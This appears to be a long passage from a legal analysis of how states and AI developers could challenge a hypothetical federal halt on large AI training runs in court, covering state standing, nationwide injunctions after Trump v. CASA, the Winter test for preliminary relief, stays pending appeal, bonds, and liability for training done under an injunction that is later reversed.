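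The state must also show that the university's loss counts as the state's own, and *Biden v. Nebraska* (2023) would help with that. Missouri challenged President Biden's cancellation of student loans because it would reduce the income of a nonprofit state government corporation that serviced the loans. The corporation had earned about $89 million in fees in 2022 and stood to lose about $44 million a year, according to the First Circuit's opinion in *Doe v. Trump*, reprinted in the government's Supreme Court petition, *Trump v. O. Doe* (Sauer, Harris and colleagues, 2026). The justices treated the loss as Missouri's and let the suit proceed.

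A state computing center that rents machines to developers would be in a similar position. The halt binds cloud providers, so the center would have to turn away large runs and lose the fees. The government might answer that the center would also save on electricity and staff. It made a comparable argument in *Doe*, where the states would have lost federal health payments but would also have been freed from providing the care. Chief Judge David Barron rejected that argument because he found nothing in the precedents to suggest that a lost payment is an injury only if it exceeds the cost of earning it.

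A halt could also harm a state through its contracts to buy AI services. If a state health agency has ordered a model from A that requires a run above the threshold, the halt prevents A from delivering it. The harm reaches the state through A, but a judge would not have to guess how A will behave, because A has no choice. The claim is much weaker if the agency only hopes to buy a better model next year. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), a dispute over federal pressure on social media companies, the states lost partly because they could not identify any speaker or topic they had been unable to follow. A state challenging the halt would likewise have to name the model it could not get.

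Lost tax revenue is harder to rely on for standing. A halt might lead a company to cancel a data center, which would cost the state property and sales taxes. But in *Florida v. Mellon* (1927), Florida argued that a federal tax would shrink its tax base by driving property out of the state, and the Supreme Court called this harm "purely speculative". The Court added in a footnote to *United States v. Texas* (2023) that a state's claim to standing can become "more attenuated" when a federal policy affects its revenue or spending only indirectly.

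A state might have a stronger case if it lost revenue from a tax on the electricity used by an existing data center that shut down on the day the halt began. The government could still argue that the owner chose to shut down when it could have used the machines for smaller training runs or to run finished models.

Both appeals courts in the citizenship cases found that the *Texas* footnote did not apply. Texas had complained about having to spend money on people against whom the government had failed to enforce immigration law. The citizenship order would have cut federal payments otherwise due to the states, and the government's lawyer in Massachusetts agreed that they would lose the money. An AI halt would rarely have that effect, though it might if a federal grant paid a state center for each large training run it hosted.

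General harm to a state's economy is the weakest injury a state could claim. Layoffs at AI companies and slower growth mainly hurt residents and businesses, and under *Mellon* the state cannot sue on their behalf. If the layoffs raised the cost of unemployment benefits, the state would have a loss of its own, but it would be the kind of indirect loss that the *Texas* footnote describes.

The government may also argue that a state injured itself. In the Washington case, it argued that the states did not have to serve children whom federal programs no longer covered. Gould replied that the states had not chosen to lose the federal money, and that Missouri too had chosen to service loans. But a judge would be much less sympathetic if a state ordered a very large model the week after the halt began, mainly to sue.

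To get a preliminary injunction, the state must also show irreparable harm. Lost money normally does not qualify, because a court can award damages later. The states could not recover damages from the federal government in the citizenship suits, so the Ninth Circuit treated their financial losses as irreparable. A state computing center that lost its rental fees could make the same argument.

### Why the citizenship order had to be blocked everywhere

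The *CASA* majority found the states' claims harder to resolve than the individual plaintiffs' claims because the nationwide injunction in the states' case was meant to protect the states themselves. On July 23, 2025, a divided Ninth Circuit panel held that the states needed a nationwide injunction. The citizenship order would have affected more than 1,100 babies born each month in the four states that sued. State agencies there used birth certificates and Social Security numbers to check who qualified for federally funded programs. If a birth certificate no longer proved citizenship, the agencies would need new systems for both children born in those states and children who moved there from states that had not sued.

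Gould rejected the government's narrower proposal, which would have made affected children eligible for benefits, partly because the government raised it too late. He also thought it would fail, because other federal laws would still require the states to verify each child's actual citizenship and rebuild their systems anyway.

Two days later, Judge Leo Sorokin reached the same result in Massachusetts, in the suit by 18 states, the District of Columbia and San Francisco. The states had given him detailed evidence of movement across their borders. In 2023, nearly 27,000 noncitizen adults living with at least one child moved to the plaintiff states from states outside the case. New Jersey residents gave birth to about 6,000 children a year outside the state.

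The government submitted no evidence in reply. Its lawyer could not confirm that he had spoken with anyone at the agencies about whether a narrower order would be feasible. Sorokin returned to *CASA*'s example of the noisy neighbor, writing that if she offered to build a soundproof wall instead of turning the music off, a judge would ask whether the zoning rules allowed it and how long it would take.

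The First Circuit upheld his decision on October 3. It read *CASA* as neither forbidding nor guaranteeing a nationwide injunction for states, and it faulted the government for failing to develop an alternative when it had the chance. The ruling is therefore less useful to a state challenging an AI halt, because the state could lose under the same test if Commerce proposed a carefully drafted order that protected the state's own projects. The Ninth Circuit's ruling is the stronger precedent because that court explained why a specific narrower order would not work.

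The Supreme Court has not endorsed either ruling on remedies. Sauer and colleagues asked the justices only whether the citizenship order was lawful, and the government's petition in the Washington case raised the same question. The justices answered it in *Barbara*, a class action, so they did not need to decide how much relief a state can get.

### How far the states' argument extends

Sohoni (2026), in *In CASA You Missed It*, argues that the decision did not change the law on state standing. She distinguishes two situations in which complete relief can be nationwide. In the first, the remedy is indivisible, as with the 2020 census form, which either asked about citizenship or did not, so a court could not remove the question for New York alone. In the second, a narrower order is conceivable but would not work in practice.

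States led by both parties won nationwide orders before *CASA*. In 2015 the Fifth Circuit declined to narrow an injunction that Texas and other states had obtained against an Obama administration program for undocumented parents, because people covered by the program could move between states. In 2017 the Ninth Circuit left in place a nationwide order against President Trump's travel ban, partly because the government had not proposed a workable alternative for a country with many connected ports of entry.

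Sohoni filed a brief against the government's position in *CASA*, so she is not neutral. But her reading fits the Court's decision to send the states' argument back to the lower courts. The justices would have had little reason to do that if the unworkability of a narrower order could never justify a nationwide one.

Judge Patrick Bumatay, who dissented from most of Gould's opinion, thought that the states lacked standing. He argued that if the Supreme Court restricts injunctions but lower courts accept weak standing claims from states, judges end up with as much power as before. He cited Justice Alito's warning in his *CASA* concurrence that state suits could become a "potentially significant loophole". Alito observed that states are often not subject to the policy they challenge, yet may ask for broader relief than the people who are.

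Judge Bumatay's objection would be stronger against most state challenges to an AI halt than it was in the case where he raised it. The four states in that case could show that they would lose federal program payments as soon as the order took effect. Most states could not show such an automatic loss if the Commerce Department stopped a training run in Virginia.

### A halt on a developer in another state

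A model moves across state lines even more easily than a family does. A developer can train it in Virginia and sell access to it in Oregon the next day, so Oregon might argue that halting the training run in Virginia injures Oregon.

A state's best case would start with its contracts. Oregon's public hospitals, courts and schools, for example, might each have ordered software that depends on new models from the five large developers, none of which trains in Oregon. An order protecting only training runs inside the state would not help them. To repair the injury, the court would have to let each developer complete the promised model wherever its data centers are, and the order would cover all five developers if the contracts did. Oregon could also argue that, because it buys through competitive bidding, it cannot know which developer it will need next year.

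The government could reply that the citizenship cases depended on more than people moving between states. A child who moved to Oregon would apply for public services, and federal law required the state to find out whether she was a citizen. A halt on AI development would keep new models from reaching Oregon, but the state would have no legal duty to do anabout their absence. It would simply be a customer whose supplier cannot deliver. If that justified lifting the halt for the whole industry, any large hospital chain that had contracts with five developers could demand the same order.

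The government has the better argument against the sample halt. Officials grant permits one developer at a time, so a judge can protect the runs Oregon has ordered without lifting the halt for everyone else. Oregon's claim about future bidding resembles A's claim that it needs its rivals freed, and a judge would probably reject Oregon's claim as speculative.

Even a narrow order could have broad effects. The sample halt restricts only training, so if a judge let A complete one large general-purpose model for Oregon, A could then sell it to customers in every state. The government would probably ask why Oregon needed a new general model when a smaller one might be enough, and the answer would depend on technical evidence about the contract.

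A halt that also punished the use of models trained without a permit would resemble the citizenship order more closely. State agencies would have to find out where every model in their software came from. Tracing the models would be even harder if courts had blocked the halt for some developers but not others, because permitted and forbidden models would be on sale together. Both appeals courts took this kind of administrative burden seriously.

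A judge could relieve Oregon of the burden of checking how its models were trained by barring anyone from penalizing its agencies or their suppliers for the state's use of any model. The Ninth Circuit rejected a comparable proposal because separate federal laws still required the states to verify citizenship. Oregon would have trouble explaining why the narrower order was inadequate unless Congress had also required states to check how their models were trained.

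Oregon could instead ask the court to bar enforcement of the halt anywhere in the state, including against private developers. The government proposed a similar order in *CASA* but later abandoned it as too broad. A judge would want to know which of Oregon's injuries such an order would remedy. A much narrower order would protect the university's run, while lost taxes and jobs are weak grounds for standing.

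An order blocking the halt only within one state would also help developers elsewhere, because they can move their computing. If the order covered Oregon, a developer in Texas could rent machines there and do its halted run. A territorial order could therefore do too much for AI training, whereas in the citizenship cases it would have done too little because families move between states.

### Coalitions and the APA

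A state can get broad relief more easily if an agency imposed the halt by rule. Once the state shows an injury of its own, it can ask the court to vacate the rule, and most courts currently do not require it to prove that narrower relief would be inadequate. One stopped training run at a state university could be enough to cancel the rule for every developer. If the halt came from a statute, or from a presidential order that no agency had yet carried out, the state would have to argue that it needs a broad injunction to get complete relief.

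States can also obtain a broad injunction by suing with other plaintiffs. Just Security gives the example of a challenge to cuts in research funding from the National Institutes of Health. The plaintiffs included almost half the states, many large universities and several associations of universities and medical institutions. An injunction limited to those plaintiffs would still have protected a large share of the funded institutions.

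States could challenge an AI halt together with their universities, cloud companies and a few developers. A court can decide whether the halt is lawful if at least one plaintiff has standing, but it may require each plaintiff to prove its own injury before granting that plaintiff an injunction. A state with only a general interest in innovation might therefore help pay for the case but get no relief of its own.

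### States that favor a halt

Any states that wanted the halt to survive could ask to intervene, or join the case as parties, on the government's side. Under Rule 24 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, an outsider has a right to intervene if the case could harm its interests and the existing parties do not adequately represent them. A judge might well find that Commerce adequately represented those states as long as it defended the halt vigorously, but could still use discretion to let them in. The states could also file a brief without becoming parties, and in federal appeals courts they would not need permission to do so.

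The government lost in Massachusetts partly because it offered no evidence and no detailed alternative. A state that favored the halt could draft an order limited to the plaintiff's own projects and explain how it would work. It could also describe the risks its hospitals or power grid would face if all five large developers resumed training. Evidence of harm to other states could persuade the judge to give less than complete relief.

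A new administration might stop defending the halt and agree to a judgment against its own rule, as the Justice Department did in the Wichita Falls immigration case. A state that wanted to defend the halt alone on appeal would then need standing, and it would face the same obstacles as a state that opposed the halt. It could not rely on its residents' fear of dangerous models, and its own losses from a future accident would depend on what developers built and what other people did with it. *United States v. Texas* would also be an obstacle, because the Court refused there to let states challenge the federal government's failure to enforce the law against other people.

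The Ninth Circuit's decision in *Washington v. FDA* (2024) is a discouraging precedent. Idaho tried to join other states' lawsuit over the abortion drug mifepristone to challenge the Food and Drug Administration's decision to stop requiring patients to receive the drug in person. Idaho predicted higher Medicaid costs, but the court found that injury too indirect. A state that predicted higher public costs from more powerful AI models would probably fail for the same reason.

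If a court stopped federal officials from enforcing the federal halt, a state could still pass its own law against large training runs within its borders, because the court's order would not cancel state law. Developers could challenge the state law separately or avoid it by training in another state.

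## Emergency relief and how long it lasts

A lawsuit over the sample halt could take a year or more, and developer A would want to train in the meantime. It can ask for a temporary restraining order on the day it sues, but such an order normally lasts at most 14 days, with one extension of the same length. For longer protection, A needs a preliminary injunction, which it has to justify. If A gets one, the government will probably ask a higher court for a stay pending appeal. The government would have to justify the stay, which would let officials enforce the halt against A again.

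### The test for a preliminary injunction

The test comes from *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), in which environmental groups tried to restrict the Navy's use of sonar off California because it could harm whales and other marine mammals. Under *Winter*, A must show that:

- it is likely to win the case;
- it is likely to suffer irreparable harm without the injunction;
- the balance of equities, which compares the harm to each side, favors A;
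- an injunction is in the public interest.

When the government is the defendant, judges usually consider the last two points together. The same test applies to a section 705 stay.

A serious legal argument may not be enough on the first point. If the judge gives A a 40 percent chance of winning, A has a serious case but is not likely to win. The Ninth Circuit, where a San Francisco company would normally sue, is more flexible. It allows an injunction when the plaintiff raises serious questions and the balance of hardships tips sharply in its favor.

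A's financial losses may count as irreparable harm, as the states' did in the citizenship suits, because A generally cannot recover damages from the federal government for an unlawful regulation. In 2021, the Supreme Court lifted a stay that had kept a federal eviction ban in force during the Covid-19 pandemic, partly because landlords might never recover the unpaid rent.

A could therefore count the rent on idle chips, though some judges also require an unrecoverable loss to be large relative to the business. A start-up with four months of cash could prove that more easily than one of the five large developers. The lost time is a separate injury, because if A's rivals abroad release better models during the halt, A may lose customers that no later judgment would bring back. A would need evidence of this, such as contracts with delivery dates. It should also sue quickly, because a judge may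 doubt that the harm is urgent if A waited three months.

### Lost months and catastrophic risk

The government would counter these losses with the same irreversible danger it would cite against vacatur. That danger is uncertain but could be enormous compared with A's loss, which is limited but nearly certain.

Judge Richard Posner of the Seventh Circuit proposed a formula for such choices in *American Hospital Supply v. Hospital Products* (1986). A judge should grant the injunction if

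P × H(plaintiff) > (1 − P) × H(defendant),

where P is the plaintiff's chance of winning the case, H(plaintiff) is the irreparable harm to the plaintiff if the judge refuses the injunction, and H(defendant) is the irreparable harm to the defendant if the judge grants it.

Suppose that A has a 70 percent chance of winning and would lose $2 billion. The left side is $1.4 billion, and A should get its injunction unless the expected harm on the government's side exceeds about $4.7 billion. If a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion, a chance of about 1 in 2,100 that A's run causes one would be enough to defeat the injunction. Nobody can estimate such a small probability reliably, so the result depends largely on a guess. Few judges use the formula, and *Winter* requires A to satisfy every part of the test.

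The formula also discounts the danger by the chance that the halt is unlawful, even though a dangerous model would be just as dangerous if the halt were unlawful. The question is whether a judge may consider a danger that the agency had no legal power to prevent.

In *NFIB v. OSHA* (2022), the Supreme Court suspended a federal rule that required large employers to have their workers vaccinated against Covid-19 or tested. The government said the rule would save more than 6,500 lives in six months, while the challengers predicted billions of dollars in unrecoverable costs. The majority thought the agency had probably exceeded its power, and it refused to weigh lives against costs because that was a job for elected officials. In *Winter*, by contrast, the justices ruled for the Navy because the public interest in trained sailors plainly outweighed the harm to the plaintiffs' interests. They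 did not decide whether the Navy had broken environmental law.

Both emergency relief and vacatur are therefore much easier to win if Commerce had no power to impose the halt than if it only explained its threshold badly. A judge could also grant emergency relief with conditions, for example by letting A train only if it stops at agreed points and lets federal experts test the model.

### Deference on national security

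Judges give considerable weight to the executive's predictions about national security because officials have more information and experience. In *Winter*, the Supreme Court relied on sworn statements from senior Navy officers about how the restrictions would affect training. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), it accepted, without demanding detailed proof, the government's view that even teaching terrorist groups to resolve disputes peacefully could help them. Officials may also show a judge classified evidence that A's lawyers cannot see, which makes it very hard to rebut.

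The justices added in *Humanitarian Law Project* that national security does not relieve courts of their duty to judge. Courts defer most on facts and forecasts, such as whether a model of a certain size could help an enemy, and less on whether a statute gives Commerce the power to act. They can also check whether the measure fits the stated danger.

Judge Lin temporarily blocked the measures against Anthropic in March. She wrote that if the department was worried about the military chain of command, it "could just stop using Claude", according to Michigan Public's *Judge temporarily blocks Trump administration's Anthropic ban* (2026).

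The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., was more deferential in April, when it refused to suspend the other designation of Anthropic. It also found that the company had not shown that its speech "has been chilled during the pendency of this litigation", as MeriTalk reported. But the judges agreed that the case needed a speedy decision, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation* (2026). That decision came on September 25, more than five months later, which could be longer than a developer's training run.

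Judge Lin's reasoning would be harder to use against the sample halt, because a limit on large training runs fits a fear of large models. A would have a better argument if the government exempted its own contractors or itself kept training models above the threshold.

### The government's request for a stay

If A wins its injunction, the government becomes the party seeking emergency relief. The traditional test for a stay pending appeal comes from *Nken v. Holder* (2009), a deportation case. A court considers four factors, of which the first two matter most: whether the applicant has made a strong showing that it will probably win, whether it will suffer irreparable harm without a stay, whether a stay would substantially injure others, and where the public interest lies.

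As written, this test favors A if the case is close. The government would have to show that the appeals court will probably reverse the injunction, and a possibility of irreparable harm would not be enough. If experts put the chance that A's run causes a disaster at 1 percent, the government could hardly call that harm likely.

To show irreparable injury, the government may not have to prove that A's model is dangerous. The CASA majority repeated a statement that a state "suffers a form of irreparable injury" whenever a court blocks its statutes, and used it to support the federal government's request for a stay. On that view, the injunction itself injures the government, and officials could wait to raise the model's danger until they argue about the public interest.

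Yaradi (2026), in *The Regrettable Rebirth of "Irreparable Harm to the Government"*, traces the idea to a 1977 solo opinion by Justice Rehnquist. He argues that the original reasons do not generally fit the executive actions the government now defends. The statement in CASA is about laws "enacted by representatives of its people", so it fits a halt passed by Congress better than one written by Commerce. Yaradi also objects that the Supreme Court often considers the government's harm without considering the challenger's. In a close case, the challenger then has to show that it will clearly win.

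This criticism has merit, because if every injunction against a policy causes irreparable harm, that part of the test no longer separates urgent cases from ordinary ones. But the government must still show that it will probably win, and the Supreme Court refused it a stay in September 2026 partly because it had not shown this.

A could also lose its protection before any court applies the full test, through an administrative stay, which briefly pauses an order to give judges time to read the papers. In November 2025, a judge in Rhode Island ordered the government to pay food benefits, and Justice Jackson paused the order while the government sought emergency relief. The Court briefly extended the pause, and the government then withdrew its request. A similar pause could stop A's run for days even if no judge had found the injunction wrong.

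### Security for the injunction

Under Rule 65(c) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a plaintiff that wins a preliminary injunction must give security, usually a bond. The bond covers the defendant's costs and damages if a court later finds that the defendant was entitled to enforce its policy. The judge sets the amount, which is often little or nothing in cases against the government.

The government could ask for a very large bond from a company that plans to spend billions on a model. It would have to tie the amount to its own likely losses, which are hard to identify. Monitoring A's run might cost the government a few million dollars. A catastrophe would mostly harm other people, and no bond could realistically cover it. A start-up would also find a large bond much harder to provide than A would, so a group of small developers should give the judge evidence of what its members can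 afford.

The bond usually limits what A would owe for an injunction that turns out to be wrong. The Supreme Court said in *W.R. Grace v. Rubber Workers* (1983) that a party harmed by a mistaken injunction has no claim for damages without a bond. But that rule concerns compensation for the injunction and does not protect A from penalties for breaking the halt.

### What happened to earlier injunctions

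The best available evidence on how long broad orders last is the Congressional Research Service's *Nationwide Injunctions and Universal Judicial Relief One Year After Trump v. CASA* (2026), which covers the 34 cases in which courts issued nationwide injunctions between President Trump's second inauguration and the CASA decision. The table gives their status on June 27, 2026, a year after CASA.

| Status after one year | Cases |
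|---|---|
| Nationwide injunction in effect | 14 |
| Injunction vacated | 5 |
| Case dismissed | 5 |
| Classwide injunction in effect | 2 |
| Classwide injunction stayed by the Supreme Court | 1 |
| Injunction narrowed to named plaintiffs | 2 |
| Nationwide injunction stayed | 2 |
| Policy vacated under the APA, without an injunction | 2 |
| Policy struck down by the Supreme Court | 1 |

Injunctions were vacated in five cases, and CASA was part of the reason in only one. Courts vacated three others for different reasons, such as a lack of standing, and the parties agreed to end the fifth. Four of the five dismissals came after the government promised to stop what it was doing, so those challengers did well without a final ruling.

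An order that lasts a year would let A finish a large model and perhaps start another. But several of the 14 surviving injunctions were still on appeal, and the researchers counted an injunction as in effect even if a court had suspended part of it, as happened in a dispute over dismissals at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau.

Courts issued nationwide injunctions in 16 more cases during the year after CASA. In almost all of them, the judge considered CASA and decided the plaintiffs needed a nationwide order for complete relief. States were plaintiffs in only three of the 16, so broad injunctions have not become a remedy mainly for states. One of the 16 protected a regulated industry. In October 2025, a judge in Kentucky blocked a federal rule on sharing customers' financial data, in a case brought by a bank. The case is encouraging for developers, though the agency was already reconsidering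 the rule and had little reason to defend it.

The researchers found the cases by searching a legal database for "nationwide" near "injunction", reading the results, and checking news reports and litigation trackers. For the second year they also searched for "universal" and reviewed the federal cases that cited CASA. They counted cases, so several orders in one lawsuit count once and two lawsuits against the same policy count twice. They included temporary restraining orders as well as preliminary and permanent injunctions.

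The figures exclude injunctions for classes that a court had already certified, and stays and vacatur under the APA unless the judge also issued an injunction. The 16 therefore do not include the New Hampshire class injunction on birthright citizenship or the June 2026 judgment that cancelled the immigration pauses for everyone. CASA left these remedies open, so the figures cannot show whether challengers now get less broad relief overall. The figures also exclude requests that judges refused, so they do not measure A's chance of winning an injunction.

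These figures also do not prove that CASA caused the fall from 34 injunction cases in about five months to 16 in a year. President Trump signed 164 executive orders in the first period and 104 in the second, so there were about 21 injunction cases for every 100 orders before CASA and 15 afterward. That is a much smaller drop than the one in the monthly totals. The comparison is rough because some injunctions had nothing to do with an executive order and others concerned orders signed long before.

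The Supreme Court stayed injunctions in at least six of the 34 cases and also limited the three in CASA. Yaradi found that the administration won 20 of its 25 emergency decisions there in 2025, but the government chooses which losses to take to the justices. It had filed only 32 applications by the end of March 2026, when more than 200 challenges to its actions were active. An injunction against an AI halt would almost certainly be important enough for an application, so the administration's record in the Supreme Court is a better guide for A than the survival rate of all 34 injunctions.

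### The force of the Supreme Court's interim orders

The justices usually decide emergency applications without oral argument, and sometimes in a single paragraph, but their orders can affect other cases. In July 2025, in *Trump v. Boyle*, the Supreme Court let President Trump remove three members of the Consumer Product Safety Commission while their lawsuit continued. It had allowed similar removals from two other agencies two months earlier, in *Trump v. Wilcox*. The *Boyle* majority wrote that interim orders are "not conclusive as to the merits" but "inform how a court should exercise its equitable discretion in like cases".

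Justice Kagan objected in dissent that *Wilcox* contained very little reasoning, so the majority was "layering nothing on nothing". Vladeck also found a serious flaw in the Court's logic in *169. Emergency Orders as Precedents*. A month after *Boyle*, Justice Gorsuch nevertheless criticized lower judges for defying the Court's emergency orders. One district judge replied that the orders leave many issues unresolved and are hard to follow. In March 2026, Justice Barrett acknowledged part of the problem, writing that the Court must balance the risk of committing itself too early against the risk of explaining too little, according to the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026).

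If the Supreme Court stayed developer A's injunction, a judge hearing developer B's request would have to take the stay seriously. B could argue that its case is different, perhaps because it challenges the halt under another statute or because the halt would bankrupt it. If the Court gave no reasons for the stay, B would have to guess which differences matter.

Litigation over mail voting shows how quickly a court order can be suspended. In March 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that told the Department of Homeland Security to compile lists of adult citizens and the Postal Service to propose a rule on mail ballots. A group of states won an order in Massachusetts that blocked these provisions for the midterm elections. On August 24, the Supreme Court stayed that order in *Trump v. California* (2026). The majority thought the states probably lacked standing and had sued too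 early, because the President had only given instructions to his own officials. In its view, the states could not create an injury by spending money to prepare for a rule that might never exist.

An AI developer could make the same mistake. If the President told Commerce to propose a halt and the developer cancelled its chip orders the next day, it would probably have to wait for the final rule to sue. The majority also found that the injunction caused the government irreparable harm by interfering with its internal work, and that an appeal would come too late for the elections. Justices Sotomayor, Kagan and Jackson dissented.

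The Postal Service had already issued its final rule three days before the ruling, but none of the justices mentioned it (Just Security, 2026). The states filed a new complaint, and Judge Indira Talwani blocked the rule on September 4. The First Circuit refused a stay on September 10 (Michigan Public, *USPS plan to restrict mail-in voting remains blocked after appeals panel ruling*, 2026).

By then a judge in Washington, D.C., was considering a parallel challenge, and on September 13 he blocked the rule too. In the U.S. Postal Service's *Supplemental Brief in Support of Application for Stay* (2026), the government told the justices that a stay in the Massachusetts case would compel the lower courts to suspend the second injunction too. It quoted *Boyle* but left out the word "equitable", which makes *Boyle*'s holding sound broader, since the case concerned a judge's discretion over remedies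 and not every decision in a similar case.

The Supreme Court did not have to decide how far *Boyle* extends when it denied the stay on September 14 in *United States Postal Service, et al., Applicants v. California, et al* (2026). The majority wrote that the government was unlikely to succeed and that the equities did not favor it. Justice Kavanaugh agreed with the result because the rule came too close to the elections, though he thought it might be lawful, according to Roll Call's *Supreme Court blocks efforts to stop mail voting this fall* (2026). Justices Alito and Thomas dissented. The ruling probably ended the attempt to apply the rule to the 2026 midterms.

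The government argued that if blocking a proposed rule was irreparable harm, blocking the final rule must be too, but it lost. So the harm described in CASA helps the government get a stay but does not guarantee one, especially when the justices doubt that the policy is lawful.

These decisions will probably come quickly. The first application took four weeks, from July 27 to August 24, according to the Manhattan Institute's *How Long Did Justice Jackson's "Kafkaesque Nightmare" Dissent Hold Up* (2026). The final one took ten days from Talwani's injunction to the denial. If A's training run takes four months, the justices could stop it well before the end. A could save the partly trained model and continue later, but it might have to keep paying for the chips.

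The justices are also unlikely to leave a halt to the lower courts for long. In his CASA concurrence, quoted by The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), Justice Kavanaugh wrote that uniformity is "often essential" for major new statutes and executive actions, even while a case is pending. If a majority stayed A's injunction, the stay would normally last until the Supreme Court finished with the case. A could be unable to train for a year or more even if it was right about the law, much as importers kept paying tariffs until a ruling struck the tariffs down.

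### Training under an injunction that is later reversed

Suppose A keeps its injunction for eight months and finishes the model. An appeals court then holds that the halt was lawful all along. A obeyed every court order, but it trained above the threshold without a permit. Officials cannot punish A while the injunction is in force, but the law is unsettled on whether they can do so afterward.

The Supreme Court faced this problem in *Edgar v. MITE Corp.* (1982). MITE wanted to take over an Illinois company by buying shares directly from its shareholders, but an Illinois law required it to register the offer with the state first. MITE sued, and a federal judge issued a preliminary injunction against enforcing the law. Three days later, MITE published its offer without registering. It eventually dropped the takeover.

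The justices had to decide whether the dispute was still live. Illinois said it would seek penalties for the unregistered offer if it won, and MITE replied that the injunction gave it a complete defense. Justice White, writing for a majority on this point, held that the threat of penalties kept the case alive. He left the defense to be decided in any later penalty case, but Illinois could never bring one because the Court went on to hold its law unconstitutional.

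Justice Stevens would have rejected the defense. In his view, the injunction only stopped officials from enforcing the law temporarily, and they could later enforce it against what MITE did in the meantime. He also thought federal judges have no power to excuse people from obeying a valid law.

Justice Marshall, joined by Justice Brennan, argued instead that courts can grant permanent immunity for acts done under an injunction, and that judges should presume an injunction grants it unless the injunction specifies otherwise. A temporary order would be of little use to a plaintiff who risked punishment for relying on it.

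Marshall's argument fits A's position well, because an injunction that lets A train now but allows prosecution later may not persuade its directors or its cloud provider to go ahead. But Stevens's argument also applies, because a halt that survives appeal was valid on the day A started its training run. The Supreme Court does not appear to have settled the disagreement since, so a cautious developer would plan as if Stevens were right.

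*Oklahoma Operating Co. v. Love* (1920) offers A some help. A laundry challenged prices set by a state commission and faced heavy penalties for each violation. The Supreme Court said that even if the laundry finally lost, a court should block the penalties that had built up during the case if the laundry had reasonable grounds for its challenge. A could ask for the same protection. The government would probably answer that the decision was about giving companies a fair way to challenge prices, and that A could have tested the halt by applying for a permit.

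A could also argue that convicting someone for doing what a court said was allowed is unfair and therefore violates due process. The Ninth Circuit accepted this kind of defense in *United States v. Albertini* (1987). A man had protested at a military base in Hawaii after the court ruled that the First Amendment protected him. The Supreme Court later reversed that ruling, but the Ninth Circuit held that the government could not convict him for protests he had held in reliance on it. A preliminary injunction is a weaker basis for reliance, because the judge decides only that A will probably win. The injunction would still help A against a criminal charge that required proof of a willful violation, but many civil penalties require no such proof.

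When A asks for the injunction, it should also ask the judge to bar the government from ever penalizing A or its suppliers for work done while the order is in force. If the judge doubts that she has that power, the government might promise not to seek penalties if A accepts conditions on the run. Without either protection, A could remain exposed to federal prosecution and civil penalties for years, since the usual time limit for both is five years.

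Congress could make the risk worse. A 2021 Texas abortion law allowed private lawsuits against people who helped with abortions after about six weeks of pregnancy, and it ruled out the defense that they had relied on a court decision that was later overruled. When a federal judge blocked the law that October, some clinics resumed these abortions, but others held back because they feared later lawsuits. The Fifth Circuit suspended the injunction two days later. A halt with a similar clause could deter developers from training models even while an injunction protected them.

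If A finished training a model before the reversal, it could argue that it may keep the model, because the sample halt bars training runs but not owning or selling what they produce. The government could ask the court to make A delete the model, under the old principle that a party should give back what it gained from a judgment that a higher court has reversed. That principle usually concerns money or property taken from the other side, and A's model never belonged to the government. If the halt also barred releasing models trained without a permit, A could be left with a model it had paid for but could not sell.

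## Whether the halt would bind some firms and not others

A federal AI halt could easily bind some developers while their direct competitors remained free to train. Other federal measures have divided businesses this way, in one case for nine months. Among the five large developers, the division would probably be short, because each can afford to sue and the government would have strong reasons to appeal. Small developers could stay bound for much longer. Even a short division could have permanent effects, because a model that one developer trained in the meantime would still exist after the courts settled the law.

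### Five developers and three courts

Suppose the sample halt is a Commerce Department rule that takes effect on March 1. Developer A sues in San Francisco and wins a preliminary injunction on March 20. B and C belong to a trade association that sues in Texas, where a judge bars enforcement against the association's members on April 3. E sues alone in Virginia, and on April 10 the judge there refuses an injunction because he thinks the rule is probably lawful. D sells a lot of software to the federal government and never sues.

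On April 11, A, B and C may train above the threshold anywhere in the country, but D and E may not, even if they rent machines in the same building. If the injunctions also cover suppliers, a cloud company may host runs for A, B and C but must turn D and E away, so it has to check every large customer against the court orders. It could have to ask a small developer to prove that it belonged to the Texas association on the right date.

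E has lost only its request for temporary protection, so it can appeal or continue its case. If it also loses at final judgment, it cannot bring the same claim again. Joining the Texas association afterward would probably not help, because the Supreme Court said in *Taylor v. Sturgell* (2008) that a party cannot escape a judgment by suing again through a representative. D is in a better position than E because it can still choose a court and sue.

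The table shows who could train without a permit under different rulings. Each row assumes that no higher court has suspended the ruling.

| Ruling in force | A | B and C | D | E | Small developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The three rulings above | Yes | Yes | No | No | Association members only |
| Injunction for a nationwide class of developers with planned runs above the threshold | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless it has lost at final judgment | Yes, if they have planned such a run |
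| Vacatur for everyone | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Vacatur limited to A and the association's members | Yes | Yes | No | No | Association members only |
| Supreme Court order suspending the injunctions for A and the association | No | No | No | No | No |
| Supreme Court decision that the halt is unlawful | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Supreme Court decision that the halt is lawful | No | No | No | No | No |

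The class would help D only if its definition included the large developers. A judge might leave them out to avoid conflicts with smaller members, and D would then still have to file its own suit.

A Supreme Court decision against the halt would help even E. The Congressional Research Service explains that the government may not lawfully enforce a policy against anyone once the Court has held it invalid. E's earlier defeat would not change that, because the Virginia judge refused to protect E but did not order it to obey the halt.

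### Why D cannot use A's victory

*Mendoza*, which lets the government reargue an issue it lost against someone else, shows how people with the same claim can end up with different rights. During World War II, Congress made it easier for foreigners who served with American forces to become citizens, with a deadline at the end of 1946. For nine months in 1945 and 1946, nobody in the Philippines had the authority to naturalize them.

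In 1975, a federal judge in California ruled for a group of Filipino veterans who had missed the deadline. The government appealed but withdrew the appeal in 1977, after a new administration took office. Sergio Mendoza, a doctor who had served in the Philippine army, applied the next year and relied on the same argument. By then the government was changing its position again, and it decided to contest applications like his.

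The lower courts held that the government could not reargue a question it had already lost. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously reversed in *United States v. Mendoza* (1984). Justice Rehnquist reasoned that the lower courts' rule would freeze the law at the first final ruling, and the Supreme Court would lose the benefit of having several appeals courts consider a hard question. The government would also have to appeal every defeat, and a new administration could not take a different view. But the government remained bound by its loss to the veterans who had won the earlier case.

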